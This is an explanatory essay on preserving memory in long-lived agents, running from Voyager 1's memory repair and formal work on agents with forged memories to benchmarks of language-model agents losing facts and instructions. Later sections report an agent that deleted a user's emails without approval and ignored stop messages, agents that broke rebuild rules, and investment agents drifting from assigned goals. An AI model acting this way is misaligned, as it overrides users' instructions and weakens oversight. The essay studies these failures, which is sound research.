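The engineers could not repair the chip, so they moved the affected code to other parts of the FDS memory. No single area was large enough to hold it all. JPL's *NASA's Voyager 1 Resumes Sending Engineering Updates to Earth* (2024) explains that they divided the code into sections, stored these in different places, adjusted them to work together, and updated other parts of the memory that referred to the old locations.

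They first sent the code that packages data about the spacecraft's condition, on 18 April. Two days later they received readable engineering data for the first time in 158 days. They then moved the remaining code, and NASA had restored normal science operations by June, according to a statement that Tangermann (2026) quotes in *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*.

The team could not test the new code before sending it, because some of the knowledge and tools needed for the repair had been lost on Earth as well. Jeff Mellstrom, a chief engineer at JPL, told EEJournal that documentation for the programming language survived, but the development tools, test hardware and software emulators were gone. The engineers checked the code only by reading it.

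The repaired code did the same job as the original, but it was stored at different addresses and used different instructions to link its parts, so a checksum of the old version could not have confirmed that the new one was right. Voyager's engineers could simply check whether readable data arrived. An agent that had to rearrange the program that applies its goals would have a harder test, because it would need to show that the new program makes the same choices as the old one, including in situations that have not yet come up.

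### What made the repair possible

A repair was possible because the fault was confined to part of the FDS memory. The computers that received commands and aimed the antenna were healthy, and engineers could still write to the rest of that memory. A similar fault in the command computer could have blocked the only route for a repair, unless its backup took over.

The engineers also had to see the damage and know what the memory should have contained. For months they could send commands but got nothing readable back. Once they had a readout of the FDS memory, they could compare it with one the spacecraft had sent before the fault. But a difference between the two did not prove that a word was corrupt, because the memory also contains variables that change in normal use.

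The remaining requirement on the spacecraft was free space in the healthy memory. Without it, the team would have had to delete something to make room for the displaced code.

Engineers planned the repair on Earth, using computers that the fault could not affect. An agent without outside help would have to keep its repair program and a reference copy on hardware separate from the memory they protect. For example, two computers could each store a copy of the other's code and have the ability to read and rewrite the other's memory. This would handle a fault in either computer, but not a single event that damaged both.

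Help from Earth depends on continued funding. The Voyager mission costs NASA about $5–7 million a year, according to Foust (2026) in *Light-day journey*, and the agency is reconsidering how it manages the many missions that have outlived their planned length. Help is also slow. NASA listens to Voyager 1 daily but sends commands only once a week, according to Fingas (2026) in *How NASA still talks to Voyager 1*.

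### Voyager 1 in late 2026

On 14 November 2026, three years to the day after the first failure, NASA learned that Voyager 1 had again stopped sending data, though its radio signal continued. IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone* reports that NASA suspects the computer that formats data for transmission. On 18 November the spacecraft was one light-day from Earth, about 25.9 billion kilometres, so a command and its reply now take two days. NASA had not announced a cause by 2 December. Suzanne Dodd, the project manager, compared the fault to the earlier one and expected data to return soon. If another memory chip has failed, the engineers will have less free memory than they had in 2024.

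Power loss or thruster failure, rather than memory, may end the mission. Voyager 1 runs on heat from decaying plutonium and loses about 4 watts of power a year, according to JPL's *NASA's Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026). In September 2026 engineers switched from three devices to lower-power alternatives already on board. Otherwise, they would have had to turn off another science instrument as early as summer 2027. NASA's list of instruments shows that only two of the original ten are still on. Joe Westlake, who directs the NASA division that operates Voyager, told Foust that he worries less about power than about a diaphragm that is breaking up in a fuel tank. Its fragments could disable the thrusters that keep the antenna pointed at Earth.

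### Repairs without waiting for Earth

Voyager 1 can make some repairs itself. In October 2026 its signal disappeared, then returned before engineers had sent any corrective commands. They found that one group of thrusters had gone offline and that the backups had turned on automatically. The software that does this, called fault protection, also puts the spacecraft into a stable state and pauses normal work until engineers can investigate. It can respond to a fault without identifying the cause. In October 2024 a command to turn on a heater triggered it, although NASA said the spacecraft should have had ample power.

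The Mars rover Opportunity handled a memory fault partly on its own. It landed in 2004 for a mission that NASA expected to last three months, and by late 2014 its flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, was failing. When the rover's software could not use the flash, it automatically stored new data in working memory. This let the rover continue its work, but whenever it shut down to save energy, it lost any data in working memory that it had not yet transmitted. Its engineers called these lapses "amnesia".

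This automatic response kept Opportunity running but did not repair the fault. Engineers traced it to one of the seven banks of flash memory and in 2015 sent software that made the rover ignore that bank. The memory lapses returned, and the team went back to operating the rover without flash. Opportunity worked until 2018, when a dust storm cut off its sunlight.

A machine with a complete spare computer may still depend on people. When the flash memory in the main computer of another rover, Curiosity, developed a fault in 2013, engineers on Earth ordered the switch to its second computer. In all these cases, the machines could respond automatically to failures their designers had anticipated, but people had to diagnose the memory faults and choose a lasting remedy.

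### Why spares run out

Voyager's engineers relocated information from a failing part to a healthy part already in the machine, whereas replacement brings in a new part. This difference matters little after one failure but a great deal over long periods.

Suppose a machine has n copies of its data on separate devices, each with an average life of T. The devices fail independently at a constant rate, and nobody replaces them. With n devices working, the first failure comes after T/n on average. The next comes T/(n − 1) after that, and so on, so the average time until the last copy fails is

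T × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

This sum grows very slowly. Five copies last 2.3 times as long as one, a hundred last 5.2 times as long, and a million last only about 14 times as long. Spares that don't age until the machine turns them on do better, but a million devices still last at most a million times as long as one.

If nobody replaced any of Finnveden's five sites, the last copy would disappear after about six years on average at the failure rate he assumed. Replacing each failed site within a day, as he assumed, raises the average to 2.7 trillion years. The sites and their failure rates are the same in both cases, so nearly all of the extra life comes from the supply of new parts.

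The supply of replacement parts depends on an industry that may not last as long as the machine. RCA introduced Voyager's memory chip in 1974 and stopped being an independent company in 1986, when General Electric completed its purchase. Half a century after the chip's introduction, an EEJournal writer looked for it and found none on sale, although a friend owned some unpackaged ones. A modern chip could hold the same bits if an engineer built an adapter. But if the whole computer changes, somebody also has to translate the programs or write an emulator for the old machine, because the new computer can't run them as they are.

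### Robots that take in new parts

A machine with no industry to supply it would have to make or find its own parts. Wyder and colleagues at Columbia University demonstrated an early step towards this in *Robot Metabolism* (2025). Their robots consist of identical motorised bars that lengthen and shorten, with magnetic ends that can join at many angles. Loose bars crawled together into flat shapes, which then folded themselves into three-dimensional ones. One robot, a tetrahedron, picked up an extra bar and used it like a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster downhill. The design also allows a robot to shed a broken bar and attach a working one.

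This is physical replacement, but only of finished parts. The researchers built every bar, including its motors, battery and electronics. The robots also relied on external computers for control.

Making a memory chip is very different from installing one. A factory has to make extremely pure silicon, print microscopic patterns on it in many layers, and keep out dust through hundreds of steps. Other factories make the equipment and chemicals, and they need chips too. No existing machine or group of machines can do all this without people. A robot that could swap modules would still help a long-lived agent with a warehouse of memory chips, because it could replace old chips as they failed. Once the warehouse was empty, the agent would again have to move its data among its remaining chips.

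## An ideal agent whose memory can be altered

Voyager 1's engineers could compare its damaged memory with an earlier readout on Earth, but an agent with no outside record has to judge its memory by the contents alone. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) asked whether even a perfectly intelligent agent could do this. They let the environment rewrite their agents' memories, and gave the agents unlimited computing power so that any limits they found would not be due to a lack of it.

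### AIXI and a memory inside the world

Their starting point is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-seeking agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. Each gets a starting weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so simpler environments count for more. AIXI drops the environments that don't fit its history, then takes the action with the highest expected reward across the rest. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no other agent does better on average under these weights, though some may do better in a particular environment. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute its choices.

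AIXI also has a perfect memory that nothing in the environment can change. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons but is not inside the game. A real agent's memory is part of its environment. This can be useful, and *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) proves that in some environments an agent can represent its history with fewer observations because objects around it already record part of that history. But the environment can change anything an agent stores in it.

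In the usual model, each step only adds an action and an observation to the agent's history. Orseau and Ring instead let the environment's output at each step replace the agent's entire memory. The environment can return the real history with one new entry added, a shortened history, or an invented one, but it can't alter the agent's program. The agent plans as if its memory were correct.

They call a history true if it has gained exactly one entry per step and no earlier entry has changed, and counterfeit otherwise.

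### Comparing the record with one's own decisions

The agent's one test of its memory is to run its program on the recorded observations and see whether it would have taken the recorded actions. This works because AIXI is deterministic, so the same memory always leads to the same action. For example, if a seed-bank agent finds a record of throwing away the last viable seeds of a species, but its program would not have done so given the earlier observations, something must have altered the record. Orseau and Ring's Theorem 1 states that an agent can prove some histories counterfeit in this way.

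The test works well against randomly fabricated histories. With two possible actions and two possible observations per step, there are 4^k histories of k steps. The agent's program allows only one sequence of actions for each sequence of observations, so only 2^k histories pass. A random history of 100 steps has about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of passing. The test is weaker against small changes. If a hardware fault flips one bit in a recorded observation, the agent will notice only if the new value would have led it to act differently later.

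The test is also weak against a forger who knows the agent's program. Every sequence of observations has a history that passes, so the forger could calculate the matching actions and make the agent remember seeing anything. The environments Orseau and Ring consider are computable, so they cannot in general calculate AIXI's choices, which are not. Orseau and Ring's next theorem gets around this by letting the agent produce the actions itself.

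### Losing experience without noticing

Theorem 2 uses an environment that repeats the following cycle, where N is any fixed even number above 2:

1. It behaves honestly for N steps, so the agent's memory grows by N entries.
2. It deletes the last N/2 entries.
3. It changes the observation in the last remaining entry, then starts again.

With N = 10, the environment has altered the memory 100 times after 1,000 steps, and the agent remembers only 500 of those steps. The agent's test never fails, because the agent did choose every remaining action after the observations that now come before it in the record. The environment always changes the newest observation, so no recorded action depends on it yet. The agent's next action responds to the changed version, so it is also consistent with the record.

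The environment could delete more than half of each stretch, keeping only one new entry out of every N, so that the agent forgets nearly its whole life. It can also learn more about the agent than the agent can detect. For example, an interrogator could offer the seed-bank agent a hundred different bribes to destroy its seeds, erasing each attempt before making the next, and the agent would remember only the last.

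### Deception despite a reliable clock

An agent with a clock would notice these deletions, because it would see that 1,000 steps had passed but remember only 500. Orseau and Ring therefore gave the agent a clock that the environment can't alter. The environment must now replace entries instead of removing them, so it has to forge actions that the agent would have taken.

They argue that this is still possible with an agent whose goal is to predict its next observation. Suppose one environment always shows 0 and another always shows 1. The agent soon predicts perfectly in either one and settles into behaviour that a simple program can reproduce. A third environment shows 0s until the agent would have settled in both of the others, then replaces its memory with the one it would have had after a life of 1s. It switches the memory back at the next step and keeps alternating forever. Both memories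 have the right length and contain the right actions, so the agent can't detect the change from the clock or its test.

The same method should work on reward-seeking agents such as AIXI, because in some environments they eventually stop exploring and become predictable. Making them explore more may not help, because they must still spend a growing share of their time collecting rewards, and the environment can forge their memories of those periods if it can predict when they occur. Encrypting the history would help only in environments that let the agent write to its own memory, and the two environments in this example don't.

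An agent that seeks knowledge, choosing whichever actions rule out wrong environments fastest, appears to be safer. Orseau had already proved that such an agent eventually learns its environment, which means that no program can always predict its next action. If one could, there could be two environments that respond identically to the predicted actions and differently to some other action. The agent would never take that other action, so it would never find out which environment it was in. An environment that can't predict the agent's actions can't keep forging them, so it can alter the memory only a finite number of times without detection.

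This argument has gaps. The learning proof it relies on concerns an agent whose memory cannot be altered. Orseau and Ring also concede that an environment might systematically change a real history into a different consistent one without predicting anything. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau added that this version of the agent works only in environments without randomness. In other environments, it could mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever. Such an agent would also be poorly suited to running a seed bank, since it values the seeds only for what it can learn from them.

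| Agent's goal | Undetected changes without a clock | Undetected changes with a reliable clock |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | No limit (proved) | No limit in some environments (argued) |
| Prediction | No limit (proved) | No limit in some environments (argued) |
| Knowledge | No limit (proved) | A finite number (argued) |

### Why an agent without reliable memory may need to act at random

An agent that can't trust its memory also has trouble choosing what to do. Orseau and Ring's Theorem 3 concerns an environment that works as follows:

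1. For the first two steps, it gives no reward and sets the agent's memory to the same fixed state each time.
2. It keeps its own record of the action the agent took at step 2.
3. From step 3 onwards, it gives a reward of 1 if the agent does something different from that action. If the agent repeats the action, it gives 0 and resets the memory to the fixed state.

A deterministic agent takes some action at step 2. At step 3 it has the same memory, so it takes the same action, gets no reward, and has its memory reset again, which means it never earns any reward. An agent that ignores its memory and picks at random from n actions repeats the step-2 action with probability 1/n, so its average reward is 1 − 1/n.

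Orseau and Ring give the random agent's average reward per step as 1/n, where n is the number of actions, and Hibbard (2015) repeats the figure in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. But 1/n is the chance of earning nothing, so the average should be 1 − 1/n. The two formulas agree when there are two actions, but with ten, the random agent earns 0.9 per step, not 0.1. With one action, the agent can only repeat itself and must earn 0, which matches the corrected formula, while 1/n would give 1. The theorem still holds whenever there are at least two actions, and the correction makes it stronger when there are more than two.

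Researchers had found a similar effect in agents that act only on what they currently observe. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) describes a machine with two states that look identical to the agent. The agent gains a payoff R at each step if it alternates between two actions, and loses R whenever it picks the wrong one. A deterministic agent without memory always picks the same action, so at best it gains R once and then loses R at every later step. An agent that picks at random breaks even on average. An agent that could remember whether the current step was odd or even would gain R at every step after the first.

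A clock would help in Orseau and Ring's environment too, because a deterministic agent could then take one action at step 2 and a different one from step 3 onwards, and earn the full reward every time. Randomness in that environment only partly makes up for the lack of a small amount of reliable memory.

Randomness also weakens the agent's test of its own history. An agent that picks actions uniformly at random might have taken any recorded action, so no record can be inconsistent with its program. Orseau and Ring leave open how a random agent could check its past.

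### How likely a memory is when the time is unknown

The agents described so far never suspected that their memories were false. Orseau and Ring also considered an agent that knows the environment can write anything into its memory. It doesn't know which of the actions in its memory it really took, or how many steps it has lived through. To choose well, it has to estimate which environments would be likely to produce its current memory.

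For an agent that only watches, they propose the following probability for a memory m:

P(m) = Σ_q w_q × (1/Γ) × Σ_t γ_t

Here w_q is the starting weight of environment q, as in AIXI. The second sum covers every step t at which q would produce the memory m. Each step has a weight γ_t, and Γ is the sum of these weights over all steps, whether or not q produces m at them. An environment that always produces m contributes its full weight w_q, while one that produces m only once contributes a small part of it.

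The steps can't all have equal weight, because there are infinitely many and their total weight would be infinite. Early steps therefore have to count for more. The answer depends on how much more, which the agent can't determine from its memory. Suppose two environments have the same starting weight, and one produces m only at step 3 while the other produces it only at step 10. If each step counts half as much as the one before, the agent should consider the first environment 128 times as likely as the second. If each step counts 10% less than the one before, the first is only about twice as likely.

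Another choice is whether to count every appearance of a memory or only the first. Philosophers have argued over a similar question in the Sleeping Beauty problem. A researcher puts Beauty to sleep and tosses a fair coin. She wakes once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with a drug erasing her memory of the first of the two wakings. When she wakes, she must judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes a continuing dispute between those who answer one third and those who answer one half.

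Orseau and Ring's formula gives one third if both wakings count equally and one half if only the first counts. If the second counts half as much as the first, it gives two fifths, which neither side defends. Orseau and Ring count every appearance of a memory. They note that counting only the first appearance would remove the need to discount later steps, but they doubt that it would reflect the memory's real probability.

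The starting weights w_q also depend on the choice of programming language, because the language affects how long a program is. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that some languages make the weights "dogmatic", so that one environment starts with a very high probability.

The problem becomes circular when the agent also acts. To choose an action, the agent has to predict what it will do afterwards. Its later self will know only its memory at that time, and will have to infer which earlier choices could have led there. Those choices depended on predictions about the later self. Orseau and Ring avoid this circularity by giving every possible sequence of past actions equal weight, as if the agent had always acted at random. Suppose the memory is a string of a hundred 1s. An environment that copies the agent's actions into its memory would have produced this string only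 if the agent happened to choose 1 a hundred times in a row. The formula therefore gives more weight to an environment that prints 1s whatever the agent does.

Equal weights make the calculation possible, but they discard useful evidence. For example, an agent whose program would always have chosen 1 should find the copying explanation quite plausible. Orseau and Ring suggest that there may be no single correct way to assign these probabilities, which they consider possibly the deepest insight of their work.

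An agent can avoid part of the problem by choosing its whole policy before anything can alter its memory. It would choose actions for every possible memory state that together maximize its expected reward. The weights on time then represent how much the agent cares about later rewards, which is part of its goal, and it no longer has to guess what time it is. Tewolde and colleagues show that finding the best such policy is NP-hard for agents that forget, even in very short games, so no known method solves every case quickly. This is a problem for any real agent, though not for one with unlimited computing power. The agent can also follow its chosen policy only if its program stays intact.

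### A small secure memory

Hibbard considers it more realistic to suppose that an agent has a small memory that the environment can neither read nor change, and a much larger one that the environment can both read and change. The agent would keep a secret key in the small memory and use it to compute a message authentication code for each record in the large memory. This code is a short tag that depends on both the record and the key. Anyone who alters a record can also update an ordinary checksum to match, but producing a valid tag requires the key. Protecting the small memory would then help the agent achieve almost any goal, so Hibbard expects agents to protect it without being instructed to.

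Keys alone don't prevent the deletions in Theorem 2, because an environment can restore an old copy of the memory together with its old tags, which are still valid. *How Efficient can Memory Checking be?* (Dwork, Naor and colleagues, 2009) calls this a replay attack. If the agent tags its whole history, a step counter in the secure memory is enough to detect the attack. But the agent would then have to reread its whole memory at every step, which would take too long if the memory is large.

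The usual solution is a tree of digests, which are checksums that are hard to forge. The agent divides its memory into blocks and computes a digest of each. It then computes a digest of each pair of digests, and repeats this until only one is left, which it keeps in the secure memory. Changing any block, even back to an older version, changes the digest at the top. To check a block, the agent recomputes only the digests on the path from that block to the top. For a petabyte in four-kilobyte blocks, the tree has about 38 levels. The top digest can be as short as 256 bits, so the agent could store thousands of copies of it in very little space.

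Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa (2024) proved in *Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead* that no method of catching every error immediately can do much better, unless the secure memory is nearly as large as the memory it checks. If an agent can wait until the end of a long series of operations to learn whether anything went wrong, it needs fewer extra reads, and the average number per operation stays constant however large the memory is.

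Efficient immediate checking also assumes that the attacker has limited computing power. Orseau and Ring's environments have no such limit, so one of them could search until it found a forgery with a valid digest. Hibbard's proposal replaces their assumptions with ones that fit real machines better, so it doesn't refute their results. Few real attackers could defeat a well-designed code, and engineers can make a small piece of hardware much harder to tamper with than a data centre.

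Like an ordinary checksum, a digest can't restore a damaged record or show that the record was true when the agent stored it. If someone swaps the labels on two seed vaults before the agent inspects them, the agent will record the wrong label for each vault and preserve the error.

### When the agent's program can change too

The agent's test of its history also relies on its program staying the same. If the environment can rewrite the program, a mismatch between the recorded actions and those the program would produce could mean that either has changed, and a match could mean that the environment changed both so that they agree.

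Orseau and Ring took up this case in a companion paper. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, first put the agent's program and memory into the environment, then let the environment carry out the agent's computations as well. The agent becomes a block of bits in the world, with no fixed boundary between it and everything else. They define the value of the block's history up to step t as

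V(π₁…π_t) = Σ ρ(π_{t+1} | π₁…π_t) × [γ_{t+1} u(π₁…π_{t+1}) + V(π₁…π_{t+1})]

where π_t is the content of the block at step t, ρ is the probability that the world turns the earlier contents into the next, and u scores the resulting history. The sum covers every possible next content. The best agent is whichever starting content, up to a chosen length, has the highest value. Its designers choose those first bits, and the world determines everything that happens to them afterwards.

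They illustrate this with a cellular automaton in which the agent is a square of cells containing a pattern they call its heart. The utility function gives 1 for every step the heart survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so the best starting square is one whose cells go on to avoid or block those patterns. The square doesn't have to contain the utility function, because the function is how the designers score the agent. It can stay the same while the agent changes into something that no longer acts by it.

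If environments can read an agent's program, then for any reward-seeking agent there is an environment that gives it a reward of 0 forever and gives every other agent a reward of 1 at each step. So no reward-seeking agent can do as well as all others in every environment, even in the long run.

The framework offers little help in building an agent because it doesn't explain how to calculate ρ, which amounts to knowing how the universe works. Hibbard objects to it for this reason, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. Orseau replies in the MIRI interview that the difficulty comes from the real world, so critics shouldn't blame the framework.

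Wyeth and Hutter see more promise in reflective AIXI, which, unlike the original, can reason about environments containing agents as powerful as itself. It still has unlimited computing power, and they consider it unclear how the agent would handle improvements to its own program.

Hibbard's secure memory could protect a program as well as a history if the agent kept a digest of the program there. The routine that checks the digest would also have to be secure, or an attacker could replace it with one that approves everything. Gács's automaton similarly relies on its rule being secure. An agent that improves its own program would also have to approve a new digest each time. As with Voyager 1's rewritten code, the digest can't show whether the new version does the same job.

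## Language-model agents over many sessions

Orseau and Ring's ideal agents lost information because the environment rewrote their memories. Agents built on language models routinely rewrite their own memories because they accumulate more text than a model can take in at once. As a result, they can lose knowledge and instructions even if the hardware preserves every bit.

### Where a language-model agent keeps its past

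A language model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends, so an agent that uses the model can learn from later events only through text. The context window limits how much text the model can take in at once. Some models released in 2026 can take in about a million tokens, which are words or parts of words.

Anything that doesn't fit in the model's context window has to go into an external store, such as files or a database. The agent writes down part of what happened, later retrieves the entries relevant to a question, and uses them to produce an answer. Writing is difficult because the agent has to decide what to keep before it knows what it will be asked.

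A single long task can also fill the context window. In a step called compaction, the program that runs the agent then has a model summarise the work so far, replaces the original text in the context with the summary, and continues from there.

### How AgingBench tests memory

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgingBench, a benchmark that measures how language-model agents get worse with use. A program generates timelines, or long series of conversations between a user and an assistant, for six scenarios: a researcher's papers, a household's budgets and diet, a company's project decisions, a software project, a personal notebook, and a mix of travel, shopping and email.

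The program plants facts in these conversations, along with similar facts that could be confused with them. In one timeline, the user mentions their library membership number, 46912, in an early session, and twelve other people's numbers come up later. At set points the testers ask for the user's number, and a program checks the reply against the correct answer.

The main experiments use timelines of 50 sessions, and others run to 200. Fifty sessions come to about 122,000 tokens, so at one session a day a million-token window would fill up in just over a year. All the facts appear in the first eight sessions, and the tests run from session 8 to session 50. Zhu and colleagues measured four kinds of loss:

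- Compression loss is the share of facts that are no longer in memory at session 50.
- Interference loss is the fall in accuracy between sessions 8 and 50 on facts that are still in memory.
- Revision loss is the share of changed facts for which the agent gives a version other than the current one.
- Maintenance loss is the extra share of stored facts that disappear if a different model takes over the upkeep of the memory at session 30.

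They tested ten memory systems. The table shows six, with the loss under the older GPT-4o mini first and the loss under the newer GPT-6 Luna second. For maintenance, the named model built the memory before the other took over.

| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval: keeps every exchange and searches them | 0% / 0% | 37% / 37% | 57% / 54% | 0% / 0% |
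| MemoryOS: keeps exchanges, adds topic summaries and a user profile | 0% / 0% | 35% / 22% | 87% / 85% | 0% / 0% |
| SimpleMem: a model extracts short entries, then searches them | 8% / 0% | 29% / 11% | 43% / 9% | 0% / 0% |
| Self-managed notes: a model adds, edits and deletes notes | 76% / 9% | 17% / 3% | 50% / 6% | −21% / 18% |
| Summary: a model rewrites one summary after every session | 88% / 56% | 15% / 21% | 56% / 13% | −3% / 24% |
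| Consolidation: latest session in full, older ones in a summary | 88% / 97% | 16% / 17% | 19% / 4% | 7% / −1% |

### Keeping everything and keeping summaries

Plain retrieval kept every stored fact, but with GPT-6 Luna its accuracy on those facts fell from 99% to 62%. Each search returns only a few exchanges, and as similar exchanges accumulate, the right one is often missing from the results. The agent rarely said it didn't know, and increasingly gave somebody else's number instead. The test may exaggerate this because its questions called for just a name or number, which discourages an agent from expressing doubt.

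A system that used GPT-4o mini to rewrite its summary had lost 88% of the facts by session 50. The summary was limited to about 2% of the length of the history it replaced. The system's measured interference loss is low only because the measure excludes facts that have already disappeared.

A user mentioned once, in session 4, that they were loyal to a cosmetics brand called VelvetEssence. GPT-6 Luna put the brand 40% of the way through its summary. As the summary grew, the mention moved towards the end, and by session 30 it was 93% of the way through. The summary then began to exceed its word limit, so the program cut text from the end, including the mention of the brand. GPT-4o mini, keeping notes on the same conversations, recorded VelvetEssence as a shop. From session 12, it named a neighbour's favourite brand when asked about cosmetics. After session 24, it deleted 86 notes in one update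 and kept five.

Consolidation tracked changes well but lost almost everything that stayed the same. An agent that relied on it could therefore lose its founding goal, which its designers might state once at the start and never change.

### Finding the step that failed

A wrong answer doesn't show which step went wrong, so Zhu and colleagues repeated the tests under three conditions. First they ran the system as built, with accuracy A₁. Then they replaced its search with a perfect one, which returned every stored entry containing the right answer or a competing one, for accuracy A₂. Finally they supplied the original passages from the conversations instead of the system's own entries, for accuracy A₃. The errors at each step are

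retrieving: A₂ − A₁

writing: A₃ − A₂

using: 1 − A₃

and they add up to the total error, 1 − A₁.

In one case, the user's budgeting app, PennyTrack, worked with ZephyrBank, while a man named Alex used CoinWatch, which worked with StarlingBank. When asked which bank the user's app worked with, six of seven systems answered StarlingBank. Three of the six answered correctly when given perfect retrieval, so their error was in retrieval. The other three answered correctly only when given the original conversation, because their stored memories no longer connected ZephyrBank to the user's app.

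GPT-6 Luna was wrong at most 3% of the time when given the original passages. When Zhu and colleagues mixed those passages into the material each system normally supplied, the model's error rate at session 50 rose to as much as 20%. Extra material can therefore cause mistakes even when the model has the right evidence.

### Why a stronger model repairs only its own steps

In plain retrieval, the model writes the search query and reads the results, but a separate index decides which exchanges to return. Upgrading the model left the interference loss at 37%. With self-managed notes, the model decides what to write, edit and delete, so the same upgrade cut compression loss from 76% to 9%. With Claude Haiku 5.5, all four losses for self-managed notes were 4% or less. However, the notes had no word limit and were loaded into the context in full, and an agent that kept adding notes for decades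 would eventually have to cut them.

A stronger model also makes better use of a complete history. With all 50 sessions in context, GPT-4o mini answered 8% of the fact questions correctly at the end and GPT-6 Luna answered 94%. But GPT-6 Luna still had trouble with answers it had to work out from many updates. In a 200-session test in which some facts changed 30 times, it correctly gave the current value 83% of the time but the number of versions only 6%. Zhu and colleagues suggest storing such answers explicitly, for example in a counter that the system updates at every change.

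A newer model can maintain a memory worse than an older one. Under consolidation, Claude Haiku 5.5 lost 88% of the facts, compared with 30% for the older Haiku 4.5. When Haiku 5.5 took over a memory that Haiku 4.5 had built, an extra 64% of the stored facts disappeared. With self-managed notes, GPT-4o mini lost an extra 18% when it took over from GPT-6 Luna, while the reverse handover saved 21%. Results varied widely between timelines, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern matters for any agent whose model will be replaced. Systems that search stored entries instead of rewriting the whole memory lost almost nothing in a handover.

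The conversations in AgingBench are synthetic, and most questions are direct requests for a name or number. Accuracy fell when the testers instead gave agents a task that depended on a stored fact, such as writing an email to "my current nutritionist". Agents may therefore do worse in real use than in these tests.

### Instructions lost in compaction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue explains that this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which "it lost my original instruction". The agent began deleting emails and continued despite three messages telling it to stop, and Yue had to run to the computer to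 halt it.

*Incident 1542* (2026), the AI Incident Database's record of the case, relies on Yue's account. Her explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, another user suggested that instructions to be proactive had contributed. Yue had deleted the ones she could find but thought she might have missed something. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the later messages.

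Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, based an experiment on the incident. They gave an agent built on the model gpt-oss-120b a similar inbox and the same kind of instruction, and compacted its context at 100,000 tokens. They then sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted emails without approval before compaction, but did so in 30 sessions afterwards.

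The instruction survived in only 25 of the summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was lost (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 where it survived (8%). Repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so losing the instruction caused much, but not all, of the harm.

Wang and colleagues then inserted 15 instructions into long conversations and tried several ways of compacting the conversations. On average, 17% of the instructions survived. Instructions near the end of a conversation were usually more likely to survive than those at the start. Calling an instruction an important constraint also helped, raising survival from 9% to 22% in one setup.

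Compacting sooner may not save more instructions over a long session, even though shorter texts are easier to summarise. In the most favourable set of conversations, about 90% of instructions survived compaction at 10,000 tokens, compared with 36% at 100,000 for the best open-weight setup. But each instruction has ten chances to be lost if the agent compacts ten times as often. If the odds were the same each time, about 35% (0.9¹⁰) would survive, roughly the same as with one compaction at 100,000 tokens.

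### Why summaries drop rules before tasks

Stronger models lose instructions too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and don't derive the new program from the old one. An average of 0.92 rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. The losses accumulate because each summary draws on the one before. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51, even though the request for a summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

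Even so, the agents' scores barely suffered, and for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the timing of compaction made little difference. The agents' work was in files that they could read again, whereas the rules existed only in the context. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the rules. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* shows that an agent's surroundings can serve as memory. In its experiments, a simple learner that could see the shortest route marked on the ground outscored one with four times as many weights and no marked route. An agent can likewise tell from half-finished work what to do next, but not what the user has forbidden.

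The pattern also appears in real use. Salle and colleagues examined 269 instructions from 44 coding sessions between people and agents. Compaction preserved 81% of them, far more than in Wang and colleagues' tests, probably in part because those tests mostly used weaker models. But it lost 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone, compared with 6% of those about what to build.

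Agents can break a rule without having forgotten it. In the program-rebuilding runs where agents cheated, they began before the first compaction, while the rules were still in their context.

### Goals that drift while their wording stays the same

An agent can also depart from a goal that stays in its context throughout. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the context, set the agent's goal as either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news stories and staff emails that put pressure on it to pursue the other goal, but none ordered it to switch.

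Each drift score compared an agent's run under pressure with a run without it. If an agent put 80% of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. With profit as the goal and a plain prompt, scores for four models ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Drift fell sharply when the prompt described profit as the agent's "one and only goal" and told the agent to ignore emissions. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

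Arike and colleagues also told agents to pursue a different goal temporarily and then return to their main one. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards. The researchers found evidence that as the context grows, a model becomes more likely to continue the pattern of its earlier actions.

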